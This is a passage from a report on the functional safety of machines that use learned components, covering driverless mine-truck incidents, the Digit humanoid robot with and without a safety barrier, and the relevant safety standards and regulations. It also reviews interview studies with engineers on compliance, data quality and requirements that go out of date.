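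In the established systems, people's safety therefore depends almost entirely on conventional technology: satellite positioning, stored routes, radio links and sensors that stop the truck when they detect an obstacle. Rio Tinto told Australia's Mining Monthly that its trucks follow predefined GPS courses and stop when they detect an approaching passenger vehicle. Neither Rio Tinto nor Fortescue mentioned a learned component in its account. LM Neuquén describes driverless mine trucks as managed by artificial intelligence but names no safety function that depends on it.

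Newer systems may rely more on perception. In July 2026, six converted trucks began working day shifts without safety drivers at a Western Australian gold mine. The supplier, EACON Mining Technology, advertises "360° perception" in *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026). The announcement doesn't explain how much of this perception is learned or whether people's safety depends on it, and it contains no safety results.

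### Incidents and their causes

The table lists documented incidents with driverless haul trucks. Only the first injured anyone.

| Date | Place | What happened | Who identified a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report published between 2015 and 2021, judging by its number | Western Australia | Truck collided with a staffed water cart | State regulator |
| February 2019 | Fortescue, Western Australia | Two driverless trucks collided at low speed | Nobody when the regulator commented in 2019 |
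| 16 March 2019 | BHP's Jimblebar mine, Western Australia | Two driverless trucks collided in heavy rain | BHP |
| Report of May 2021 | Western Australia | Two trucks moved off as workers were about to board | State regulator |
| August 2023 | Goonyella mine, Queensland | Truck reversed into an excavator | State inspectorate, in part |
| August 2025 | BHP's Escondida mine, Chile | One truck hit a shovel and another overturned | Nobody; a union reported both |
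| 12 November 2026 | Centinela mine, Chile | Truck went over a drop | Nobody yet |

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-time collision between a driverless truck and a water cart. A controller had told the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed only in the control system, with no signs or markings on the ground. The water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for monitoring the truck's path but was not fully aware that the truck was about to turn. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not avoid it. The cart's driver had minor injuries.

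The regulator blames the mine's road planning and release procedures. The truck followed its instructions, so the main fault was in the controls around it, though its detection system also failed as a final safeguard. A better object detector would have helped only if it had given the truck more time to stop.

The near miss in 2021 shows why a stationary truck isn't necessarily in a safe state. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) explains that a communications trailer failed and two trucks stopped. The trucks still had contact with the system and had stopped only because vehicles near them had lost it, but staff assumed that the trucks themselves had lost contact and sent two operators to drive them away by hand. Staff then deactivated the nearby vehicles one by one. Deactivating the last one removed its safety bubble, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed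 their previous task. One operator climbed into a cab and took control, while the other got out of the second truck's way.

DMIRS found that the operators had not looked at the mode lights, which would have shown that the trucks were waiting rather than suspended. It also criticised the radio network's limited backup and staff's ability to override a critical safety control. The trucks' failure to detect a person about to board also contributed.

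In a similar incident at Goonyella, an excavator's operator lowered the bucket and left the cab after a communications failure. Communications returned while the operator was on the way back, and a truck already positioned for loading reversed into the excavator and damaged a hydraulic cylinder. Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects, and the inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart after a loss of communications. The mining union's safety representative argued that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground in the area.

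All three incidents match risks listed in the 2015 code, which include intersections that exist only in the software, communications failures, and people approaching a failed machine. The hazards were therefore known, but the mines did not control them well enough. No truck mistook an unfamiliar object for something harmless, which is the most typical failure of a learned component, but these trucks have little learned perception that could fail in this way.

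The Jimblebar collision is harder to attribute to either the truck or the site. BHP said that rain had made the road slippery, and one truck slid into the other. The loaded truck was travelling at 27 km/h. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, it would stop in 22 metres on a dry road but need 64 metres if the wet surface left only a quarter of the braking power. The traffic system can reserve this longer distance only if someone has reported the poor grip or a sensor has measured it. According to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, the regulator stressed that operators in distant control rooms must verify local conditions. Mining Technology points out that the code offers little guidance on heavy rain beyond a general remark about stopping work in bad weather.

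The Chilean incidents could include failures of the trucks themselves. The union at Escondida said that one truck had left its circuit and overturned, and that another had hit a loading shovel a week later (La Nación's *Mineros chilenos denuncian fallas en camiones autónomos*). The union called these equipment failures, but it had an interest in pressing BHP to change its practices, and no regulator's finding supports or contradicts that claim.

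The truck at Centinela lost communication before it went over the drop, but investigators have not established that the loss caused the fall, according to Diario El Zonda's *Un camión sin conductor cayó en una mina de Antofagasta*. Diario Huarpe's *Camión autónomo cayó en una mina de Chile tras perder señal* suggests that the remote operator could no longer steer or brake. That would better explain the fall if the truck was remote-controlled, because a driverless truck steers itself and should stop when it loses the signal. If the loss of communication did contribute, investigators will need to find out why the truck didn't stop in time.

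### What the companies' safety figures can support

BHP's chief technical officer said that truck automation at Jimblebar and Newman had reduced potentially fatal near misses by 90%, AMSJ reported. The figure covers two sites, comes from the company that introduced the trucks, and counts near misses rather than injuries. Two driverless trucks that nearly collide endanger nobody if no one is close by, so some of the reduction may be due to the empty cabs. That is still a real benefit, but it is little evidence of the risk to someone in a water cart or on foot. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of the trucks from that of the stricter access rules and traffic control that come with them.

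The first independent evaluation of driverless truck incidents at a mine came in 2020, 12 years after Komatsu began selling its system. Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, compared the causes of incidents with the experiences of people who worked around the trucks.

The world's fleet is now large enough for much better statistics. If each of the 3,832 trucks runs for 6,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for about 23 million hours a year. Showing with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur at a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 30 million hours without one, which the fleet would accumulate in about 16 months. But the trucks have already had collisions, so a real estimate would require a complete count of dangerous events from every operator. It would also have to be made separately for each manufacturer's system and account for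 how strictly each mine controls access.

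## Learned robots in fenced work cells

A warehouse can put a barrier around a robot that needs only a few metres, whereas a mine has to control access to a zone that may stretch for kilometres. Agility Robotics, an American manufacturer, builds a two-legged robot called Digit that carries plastic bins between shelves, carts and conveyor belts. The company says in *Built for the Real World* that every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. Agility's customers include Amazon, the logistics company GXO and the car parts maker Schaeffler. Digits had worked for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites by September 2026, according to company figures in Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5*.

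Agility uses reinforcement learning in simulation to train the controller that coordinates Digit's limbs, as NVIDIA's *Scaling Humanoid Robot Intelligence for Enterprise Applications* describes. Once the controller has gone through millions of simulated attempts, the engineers run it in a second simulator with different contact physics to find movements that depended on quirks of the first. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the robots don't rely entirely on AI, because AI can give wrong answers and a machine this heavy must not act on them.

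### The barrier, the sensors and the stop

Johnson describes the barrier as about waist high. At a Schaeffler factory, where Digit carries baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt, the barrier is plexiglass. The current model, Digit 4, can't detect people nearby. It uses its cameras for its task, for example to read QR codes that show where it is standing relative to a rack, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025).

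In a conventional robot cell, the sensors that protect people are at the entrance. A switch on the gate or a light curtain across an opening triggers a stop when someone comes in.

The third generation of Agility Robotics' robot Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell over when it lost communication with the controller. Digit now carries its safety controller on board, a dedicated industrial computer that can intervene if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. In March 2025, Agility announced emergency stop buttons on the robot and on a wireless handheld control.

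These buttons trigger a Category 1 stop. The motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest without falling, and then the safety controller switches them off. A Category 0 stop cuts the power at once.

### Why a balancing robot has no simple safe state

Cutting the power makes a press ram and most robot arms safe. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that cutting power to a walking humanoid can cause a fall that is more dangerous than the original hazard. In Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses*, Agility co-founder Jonathan Hurst says the robots work behind a barrier because they are constantly balancing and could fall.

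A rough calculation shows how little time people would have. If the robot were a uniform rigid rod of height L tipping over at its feet, its head would hit the floor at a speed of

v = √(3gL)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. For Digit, which is about 1.75 metres tall, v is 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h. If the robot is leaning by 5 degrees when the motors lose power, it reaches the floor in about 1.25 seconds. Real legs would buckle and change the path of the fall, but about 73 kilograms would still fall near anyone standing beside it.

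Robots that work in contact with people usually have limits on motor force. These limits do little to protect people if the robot falls, because gravity supplies the energy.

A Category 1 stop avoids the fall as long as the motors, the balance sensors and the balance controller all work. If a fault in one of them caused the stop, a controlled stop may be impossible. If the learned controller also keeps Digit upright during the stop, people's safety depends on a learned component for those few seconds, even if a simple computer triggered the stop.

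The barrier largely removes this dependence, because a robot that falls with nobody in reach damages only itself. But the cell has to be large enough to contain the fall. A rigid robot 1.75 metres tall would fall across the top of a one-metre barrier if its feet were less than about 1.4 metres away, and outstretched arms or a tote would reach further.

The entrance raises a similar problem, because the robot has to stop before a person who opens the gate can reach it. Suppose Digit needs three seconds to stop and the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The person covers 4.8 metres in that time. With another 1.75 metres in case the robot falls, the gate would have to be about 6.5 metres away. In a smaller cell, the engineers can use a gate that stays locked until the robot has stopped and its motors are off.

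### Rating the protective function

Digit's cell separates the task function from the safety function. The learned controller moves totes, while the barrier, the gate and the safety controller protect people. If the learned controller performs badly, Digit drops totes or falls over, and the safety case doesn't need to show how often this happens.

That is useful because general-purpose learned controllers are still far from industrial quality. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) judged 324 models that can directly control a robot's movements against 149 criteria, and even the best model met only a fraction of them. The researchers, two of whom work for Siemens, used a language model for most of the 48,276 judgements and checked its method against experts. The criteria also include factors such as cost and ease of integration, so the result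 doesn't measure safety alone.

Machine builders must rate the protective function, and they use either ISO 13849, which has five performance levels (PLs), or IEC 62061, which uses SILs 1 to 3 from IEC 61508.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
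| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

Under ISO 13849, engineers find the required performance level (PL) by asking whether the injury could be serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard often or for long periods, and whether they could avoid it. For a locked cell, they might answer that a falling robot can cause serious injury, that people rarely enter, and that they could hardly get out of the way, which gives PL d. If people worked beside the robot all day and still couldn't avoid it, the required level would be PL e. Restricting access therefore lowers the required rigour, as a lower exposure class does in the car standard.

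ISO 13849 also grades the architecture of the safety function in categories, which are unrelated to the stop categories. In Category 3, for example, no single fault may disable the protection. Automation World reports that Digit's onboard safety controller provides functions rated PL d.

An independent laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has also inspected Digit at a customer's warehouse for mechanical, electrical and interaction hazards. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* therefore calls Digit a "regulatory-approved asset". This is too strong, because the company notes that such evaluations apply only to the site inspected. The inspection supports the narrower claim that this robot was acceptably safe in this cell.

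### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the source of the technology classes in the third edition of IEC 61508. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the technical report covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. It also covers AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. It contains guidance but no binding requirements, as the certification company Nemko Digital emphasises.

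Engineers classify each use of AI in two ways. The usage level describes how the AI can affect safety.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network that stops a robot when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but can't make its decisions automatically | A network that looks for wear in the safety brake and informs a technician |
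| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates the rules for the stop |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A walking controller that makes the stop function act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so well that it can't affect it | Software on another computer that plans the order of the totes |

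The technology class describes how well engineers can show that the AI itself is safe. Engineers can develop and assess class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards aren't enough for class II, but engineers can still identify the properties the AI needs and find methods to achieve and check them. For class III, engineers can't identify such properties and methods.

The introduction to the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), helps to decide which class a model belongs in. A model can be transparent and complete enough to satisfy existing safety requirements if a scientific theory explains how the input quantities determine the output, but compliance is hard to demonstrate without such a theory. No theory describes what a person looks like in a camera image, so a learned person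 detector belongs in class II at best.

The combination of level and class determines what developers have to do:

- **Class I, levels A1 to C:** they apply the existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II, levels A1 to C:** they need additional requirements suited to the usage level. For these, the document divides the AI system into three stages, from acquiring data through deriving the model to producing outputs. Developers choose the desired properties for each stage, then acceptance criteria and methods to check them.
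- **Class III, levels A1 to C:** the document contains no set of methods known to reduce the risk enough.
- **Level D, any class:** the AI has no special safety requirements, but the conventional measures around it must still meet the existing standards.

Level D is attractive because the developer doesn't have to prove anything about the network, but the network must actually be separate from the protection. Digit's learned controller might qualify for level D if the gate stays locked until the robot has no power, because the controller then can't affect the protection. When opening the gate only triggers a stop, a controller that often has the robot work near the entrance makes an accident more likely if the stop fails, which suggests level C. If people relied on the same controller to keep the robot from falling during the stop, it would be part of the safety function and belong in A1.

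Removing the fence therefore makes safety depend on two learned components. The robot needs a way to detect people, and a failure of its balance controller would now endanger someone.

### A person detector as the safety function

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, 2026) describes a learned component that protects people directly. In the paper's scenario, trained workers share a production hall with driverless transport vehicles and a fixed robot arm. A network monitors the area around the arm and triggers a stop when it detects a person. If a transport vehicle comes near, the arm keeps working, because a collision between two machines doesn't count as a safety hazard.

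A light curtain would stop the arm for every vehicle, so the learned detector should cause fewer interruptions. But it also introduces a new kind of dangerous error. The arm keeps moving if the network classifies a person as a vehicle or misses someone crouching behind one. The opposite error, classifying a vehicle as a person, only stops the arm needlessly.

The top-level requirement is that a forceful collision between the arm and a person must be improbable. The team assigns parts of this requirement to the mechanical design and parts to the network, which also needs a performance level. Kurzidem and colleagues think they can't derive definite requirements for the network's performance at the outset, so they start with an incomplete specification and repeat the life cycle from ISO/PAS 8800 until they have enough evidence for a safety argument. They use this car industry life cycle because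 standards for industrial machines have no equivalent yet.

Repeated improvement is a reasonable way to develop a detector, but it doesn't establish when the evidence is enough. In their process, the people concerned renegotiate any requirement that the system can't meet. They can restrict the area or slow down the arm, but the tolerable risk to a worker shouldn't depend on how well the network turns out to perform. Pai's analysis of the airport sign detector shows that developers can at least calculate a target in advance, if they state their assumptions.

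Such a target is hard for a person detector to meet. Suppose people cross the robot's path ten times an hour, and the robot hits everyone the detector misses. The detector must then miss fewer than one person in ten million to stay below one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper limit of PL d. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take 30 million independent encounters without a miss. The robot wouldn't hit everyone the detector misses, and a second sensor could relax the limit on misses, but developers would have to justify both corrections.

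The operating conditions also include assumptions about people. Kurzidem and colleagues assume that workers walk at no more than 1.6 metres per second. If detection and stopping together take 0.8 seconds, a worker walking at that speed covers 1.3 metres before the arm stops, and one running at 4 metres per second covers 3.2 metres. Unlike a rule against running, a fence does not depend on workers' compliance.

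Systems without fences can obtain conventional ratings. According to Sensory Robotics' release in Vision Systems Design, *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System*, the company's SR-1 monitors the space around a robot in three dimensions and has reached PL d in Category 3. Its calculated rate is 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 660 years of operation. Such rates don't count cases where a fully working sensor fails to recognise a person.

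### Digit without the cell

On 15 September 2026, Agility presented Digit 5, a humanoid robot it designed to work close to people without a barrier (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). Agility calls this "cooperative safety", meaning that people and robots share a space but keep a safe distance.

Digit 5 uses AI and several sensors to detect people. It can walk around them, stop or sit down, and a separate safety controller triggers these responses if someone comes too close, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Sitting is something like a safe state, which the robot lacks when standing, because it has less far to fall. But sitting down takes time, and the balance controller has to keep working until the robot is seated. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms, so in the rigid-rod calculation it would hit the floor with almost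 twice the energy of its predecessor if it fell.

The separate controller resembles the one in Digit 4. In the cell, a gate switch can trigger the stop, but on the open floor the controller has to act on the learned detector's output. However high its own rating, the controller can't respond to a person the detector has missed, so the detector is an A1 use.

Johnson told McKinsey that cooperative safety was a hard problem but that Agility had solved it. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, was more cautious in TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, describing the robot's computer as part of a safety case that the company was still building. He said the sensors were vision-based but declined to name them. Agility plans early access for customers in the first half of 2027 and general sales by the end of that year.

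The record of the earlier models gives little support here. Even if there had been no dangerous failures in 65,000 hours, that would show with 95% confidence only that the dangerous failure rate is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which corresponds to PL a. Barriers also kept people away from the robots during those hours, so the record provides no evidence of how well a detector recognises people.

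The computer and much of the safety software come from NVIDIA, whose manager Amit Goel told Quartz (2026) that a cage or a sensor-triggered stop is not enough for a humanoid. NVIDIA benefits from that view because it sells the alternative. It also promotes fixed cameras that form a "virtual fence" around a driverless forklift, which runs at full speed until a worker enters the area. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept, according to NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety*, but inspection of a concept comes well before approval of a finished installation.

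### The robot standards and the successor to TR 5469

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 its installation in a cell or other application. The 2025 edition, which replaced the 2011 one, states more precisely the performance each safety function needs and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could endanger people. It also incorporates the rules in ISO/TS 15066 for robots that work alongside people. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026) describes ISO/TS 15066 as a table of the force, pressure and energy the human body can withstand. The new edition uses "collaborative" to describe an application and no longer a robot, because the same arm can be harmless with a soft gripper and dangerous with a knife.

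ISO 10218 is mainly about robot arms, which don't fall over. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a set of slides from the standards organisation ASTM, ranks stability as the most important safety concern for humanoids and notes that no current standard fully covers it. ISO began work on such a standard, ISO 25785-1, in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*.

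ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels they have. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so a controlled environment is a condition for using the standard. A second part will deal with integrating the robots into a workplace.

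ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft under review in September 2026, and ISO's national members have not yet voted on it. In July 2025, Automation World reported that completion could take up to four years, so Digit 5 may go on general sale before the standard is finished. Agility is helping to write the standard, and it brings practical experience but also has an interest in requirements its product can meet.

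The successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is unfinished too. It will contain requirements as well as guidance for the same three uses of AI, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In May 2024, the committee dropped the plan for a single document and registered a specification in several parts, with the requirements in Part 1. In April 2026, Kurzidem and colleagues called it the most promising upcoming standard but noted that developers couldn't use it yet. Until it appears, the developer of a class II person detector has to agree on the additional requirements with an assessor in each project.

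Agility Robotics, which also contributes to this specification, wants it to be based on two principles: developers should measure how well a model performs and identify the conditions that make it fail, and they should monitor deployed systems for poor performance, unforeseen conditions and drift.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. For most machines, manufacturers may continue to check compliance themselves. Annex I lists exceptions that an independent conformity assessment body must check, even if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. These include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

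The regulation thus makes much the same distinction as TR 5469. A learned controller that only moves totes behind a fence doesn't trigger this assessment, because it ensures no safety function. A learned person detector ensures one, so it needs the assessment if it counts as "self-evolving", a term the regulation doesn't define. The term clearly covers a detector that keeps learning on the factory floor. It is less clear whether it covers one that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes. A cautious manufacturer would involve an assessment body in both cases, because even a frozen network has behaviour that nobody specified.

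Continued learning also makes earlier test results less reliable, as the introduction to TR 5469 warns. A detector that keeps learning from thousands of workers in yellow vests might get worse at recognising a visitor in a grey coat.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves after the sale. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The limit on movement applies even if the learned part only performs the task. In a fenced cell, the barrier helps enforce this limit, whereas a robot on an open floor has to measure its own position reliably enough to stay within it.

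Agility plans to sell Digit 5 in the EU and expects it to carry the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. Agility plans general sales for the end of 2027, so the new regulation will apply, and the person detector will be an early test of how assessment bodies interpret "self-evolving".

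## What engineers report about standards and operating limits

Interview studies are better evidence of how engineers in general work than Agility's public explanation of why it puts a barrier around Digit, which is a company's account of its own product. In *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis from June 2026, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) asked people in the car industry about ISO/PAS 8800, the industry's document on AI. In *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) asked practitioners how they judge their data. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) asked how requirements change while engineers develop the software that recognises objects around a car.

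| Study | Interviewees | Field | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld | 18: ten in safety or conformance roles, five researchers, three others | Cars that depend mainly on software | Two rounds, of 12 and 6 people |
| Gopinath and colleagues | 16, from nine organisations | Nine in automotive and safety-critical AI, three in telecoms, three in data services and foundation models, one in industrial automation | April to June 2026 |
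| Saeeda and Abraham | 13 practitioners and three researchers | Automotive perception | March to June 2025 |

All three teams labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes. This method can show what kinds of problem exist, but too few people were interviewed to measure how common they are. The researchers also relied on what interviewees told them and did not observe them at work. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld warn that safety engineers may give idealised answers because their job is to argue that products comply.

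The studies are also less independent than they look. Each team includes researchers from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, and 11 of the thesis's 18 interviewees work in Sweden. Interviewees are anonymous in two of the studies, so the same person could appear more than once. Saeeda and Abraham print each interviewee's job title and employer, which may have made some of them cautious if they knew this in advance. They report 13 companies but list only 11.

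### Engineers know ISO/PAS 8800, but few companies have procedures for it

Some of Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld's interviewees had heard of ISO/PAS 8800 or read it. Most knew about such topics in general but had no practical experience, so the researchers gave each of them a short introduction. The interviewees' organisations largely lacked formal procedures for following the document. One IT architect had heard that colleagues were thinking about it and felt the company should address it.

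This finding doesn't measure the adoption rate. It comes mainly from the first round of interviews, in which only four of the 12 interviewees were safety engineers. A large carmaker could also have a specialist team that an interviewee had never met, and the document was only 18 months old when the thesis appeared.

The thesis offers two explanations for the low uptake. No law requires companies to follow the document, and its requirements will probably change, so a company that builds its procedures around the 2024 text may have to revise them later. One industry researcher said such documents are supposed to develop this way: a committee publishes a first version, outsiders find mistakes, and a better version follows. ISO has begun work on a full International Standard, which gives companies more reason to wait. But the same researcher called the relationship between industry and standards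 "a chicken and egg thing". If every company waits for the improved version, the committee will have little practical experience to draw on when improving it.

### What people say about complying with ISO 26262

Because so few people had used ISO/PAS 8800, the researchers treated ISO 26262 as a substitute. The answers therefore mostly reflect conventional safety work, and the researchers acknowledge that some may not apply to AI.

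Engineers complain mainly about timing. Car companies increasingly release software in small, frequent updates, while both documents are written for projects that move in order from requirements to tests. One functional safety engineer said that programmers commonly write a function first and a systems group analyses its hazards afterwards, when the group can only approve or reject the existing design. Another said that teams had put working software first and left the requirements until the end, then regarded ISO 26262 as an obstacle when someone tried to correct this.

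Late checks are a particular problem for learned components, because a failed check can mean collecting new data, retraining the network and verifying it again. The thesis also cites earlier work in which updating the safety case for one bug fix in a released product took more than two weeks.

Under ISO 26262, companies are supposed to analyse how their software can fail, but another industry researcher said that real software has millions of failure modes and nobody can analyse them all. The researcher said that companies also can't prepare a safety case for each of thousands of updates, so they show auditors that they are doing some of the work, and the auditors are usually understanding. "Nobody does that, even though everybody claims here, we are ISO 26262 compliant," the researcher said.

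Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld conclude that the burden leads many companies to take shortcuts or even lie about compliance. Their only supporting quotation about lying is this one, from someone who doesn't work as a safety engineer. The pressure they describe is plausible, and the other interviews partly support it, but the thesis has no evidence of how many companies make false claims.

Interviewees also distinguished between complying with standards and being safe. One AI researcher thought society had to decide how good a system based on probabilities must be, because people forgive a human driver more readily than a machine for the same accident.

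In the second round, the researchers asked six specialists in safety and conformance whether AI tools could take over some of this work. Engineers would use these tools to develop a car, not to control it. The specialists accepted the most automation for managing data and checking whether a system meets its written requirements. They accepted less for judging whether the system is safe in the real world, and the least for turning safety goals into requirements. One had found that an AI tool could produce a hazard analysis that reads well but is technically wrong.

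All six engineers rejected development without human involvement, mainly because a person or company has to be accountable when something fails. Most said they would want a person involved even if the tool worked as well as their best colleague.

### Requirements and evidence go out of date

Frequent updates can also make existing requirements obsolete. Saeeda and Abraham use the term "requirements debt" for requirements that are incomplete, inconsistent or outdated and that someone will have to correct later. For example, a perception system that only detects and classifies objects might get a new model that also predicts where they will move. The developers then need requirements for how far ahead, how accurately and how quickly the model must predict. If nobody writes them, the predictions have no acceptance criteria, and the tests may not check the predictions.

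New sensors cause a similar problem. A camera with a different resolution or range can invalidate the settings that combine its images with radar data. If the team postpones recalibration, the software is still set for the old camera while the requirements describe the new one.

Safety evidence can go out of date too. One software engineer said that risk analyses give different scores as tools and methods change, so the team has to adapt its tests. Saeeda and Abraham infer that safety checks often lag behind the system and no longer represent its current operating conditions. This is credible, but it depends heavily on their interpretation, because most of the remarks they quote on safety are only about its importance.

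They also blame the rapid evolution of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, though the editions in force during the interviews dated from 2018 and 2022, so the texts had hardly been changing. An engineering manager gave a better example of changing requirements. Euro NCAP's consumer safety tests used to be the only ones, but testers had begun to adapt them for each country. A developer who sells one perception system in several markets then has to keep several sets of requirements up to date.

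Two interviewees described different ways to judge performance, and the difference affects where a car may safely drive. A machine learning engineer accepted that an update could make performance worse in one respect if it brought a more important improvement elsewhere. A solution architect instead described calculating accuracy for all scenarios and using the worst result. The following figures are invented:

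| | Pedestrians detected by day | Pedestrians detected at night | Average, with 80% of encounters by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 98% | 94% | 97.2% |
| New version | 99.5% | 92% | 98.0% |

The new version is better on average but worse at night. If the requirement is 93% in every condition, the developer has to improve the update, withhold it or exclude night driving from the ODD. Engineers who set the ODD once and track only the average would miss the drop at night. Neither interviewee linked the method to an ODD, so the study can't show whether their companies check operating limits after each update.

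### Data that leave out the most dangerous situations

Gopinath and colleagues found that practitioners in safety-critical work consider a data set representative if it covers the situations in which the system has to act safely, including rare ones. The researchers did not ask about standards or operating limits as such, but this criterion is closely related to them.

A product owner who analyses data from vehicle fleets reported that the most severe crashes destroy the car's recording equipment, so the data never reach the developers. By this account, a team can study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important 10%, which include 95% of the fatal accidents. If those percentages are right, the data cover 90% of all crashes but only 5% of the fatal ones, so the share of fatal accidents in the data is 18 times too low. A developer who used these data to decide where a car can drive safely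 could therefore include conditions in which the most severe crashes happen.

More driving would not fill this gap, because the equipment would keep failing in the same crashes. The same product owner used artificial scenarios for rare cases. Another participant doubted whether computer-generated images capture real conditions, and a third applied different standards to training and validation data. That distinction is sensible, because an unrealistic image may still help a network learn but can give false confidence in the network when used to test it.

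Checking the data is also difficult. One engineer said that laser-scanner data can contain misplaced lane markings that automatic checks can't detect, and that the data sets are too large for people to inspect completely. The team trains a first model and looks for sequences in which its output differs sharply from the human labels. This finds many mistakes, but the model learned from the same kind of labels, so if the labellers consistently misunderstood one type of marking, its output will probably match their incorrect labels.

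Practitioners also find it hard to trace a failure to its cause. In older designs, separate modules recognise objects, plan a route and control the car, so engineers can inspect what passes between them. In newer "end-to-end" designs, one network turns camera images into driving commands. One participant called this a "pixel to torque" problem, because the fault could lie in the images, the training data or the network itself. In one case, an uneven mix of regions in the training data made a model favour one direction when driving.

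Part of the difficulty is organisational. Different teams are responsible for the sensors, labels, model and tests, but nobody is responsible for the whole chain, so a defect can pass through several stages that each look correct. An assessor who asks why the evidence covers a particular operating condition may get a good answer from each team about its own part but no answer about the whole chain.

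### Reasons for restricting the environment

None of the three studies made the operating environment a main subject of its questions, and none reports that practitioners work only in controlled environments. Many of the interviewees develop systems for public roads, which are not controlled environments. These interviewees may still restrict their systems by speed, weather or road type, but the studies don't establish how often or why.

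*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), an older survey of the technical literature, explains that safety standards suggest restricting where critical machine learning functions operate because the technology isn't mature enough. It recommends that developers do the same after a thorough risk assessment. This safety reason is based on standards and research papers, not on interviews with engineers.

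*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) is based on interviews. Its researchers chose companies that work with both safety-critical systems and machine learning, and looked for people in different roles so that they would hear more than the developers' view. They asked how using machine learning in critical systems affects engineers' ability to specify training data. Both training data and runtime monitors are directly relevant to operating limits.

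In 2023, engineers in the car industry didn't have ISO/PAS 8800 to guide such specifications. Now they do, but part of the difficulty is that their companies haven't turned it into everyday procedures. The systems have also become harder to specify since then where end-to-end networks have removed the boundaries between modules, or where models generate and check part of the data.

Outside these studies, some developers have given reasons for particular restrictions. The table compares their reasons with those in the literature survey and the thesis.

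| Restriction | Who gives the reason | Reason | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A barrier around the robot Digit | Agility's co-founder | The robot is constantly balancing and could fall | Safety |
| A limited operating domain for critical functions | *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* | The technology isn't mature enough | Safety |
| A minimal ODD for the emergency brake SMIRK | Its developers | They wanted to be able to complete the safety case | Ease of certification |
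| Fewer variants of each vehicle | Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld | Engineers can't test every combination of hardware and software | Cost of testing |
| Human involvement when AI tools do safety work | Safety specialists in the thesis | A person or company must be accountable | Liability |

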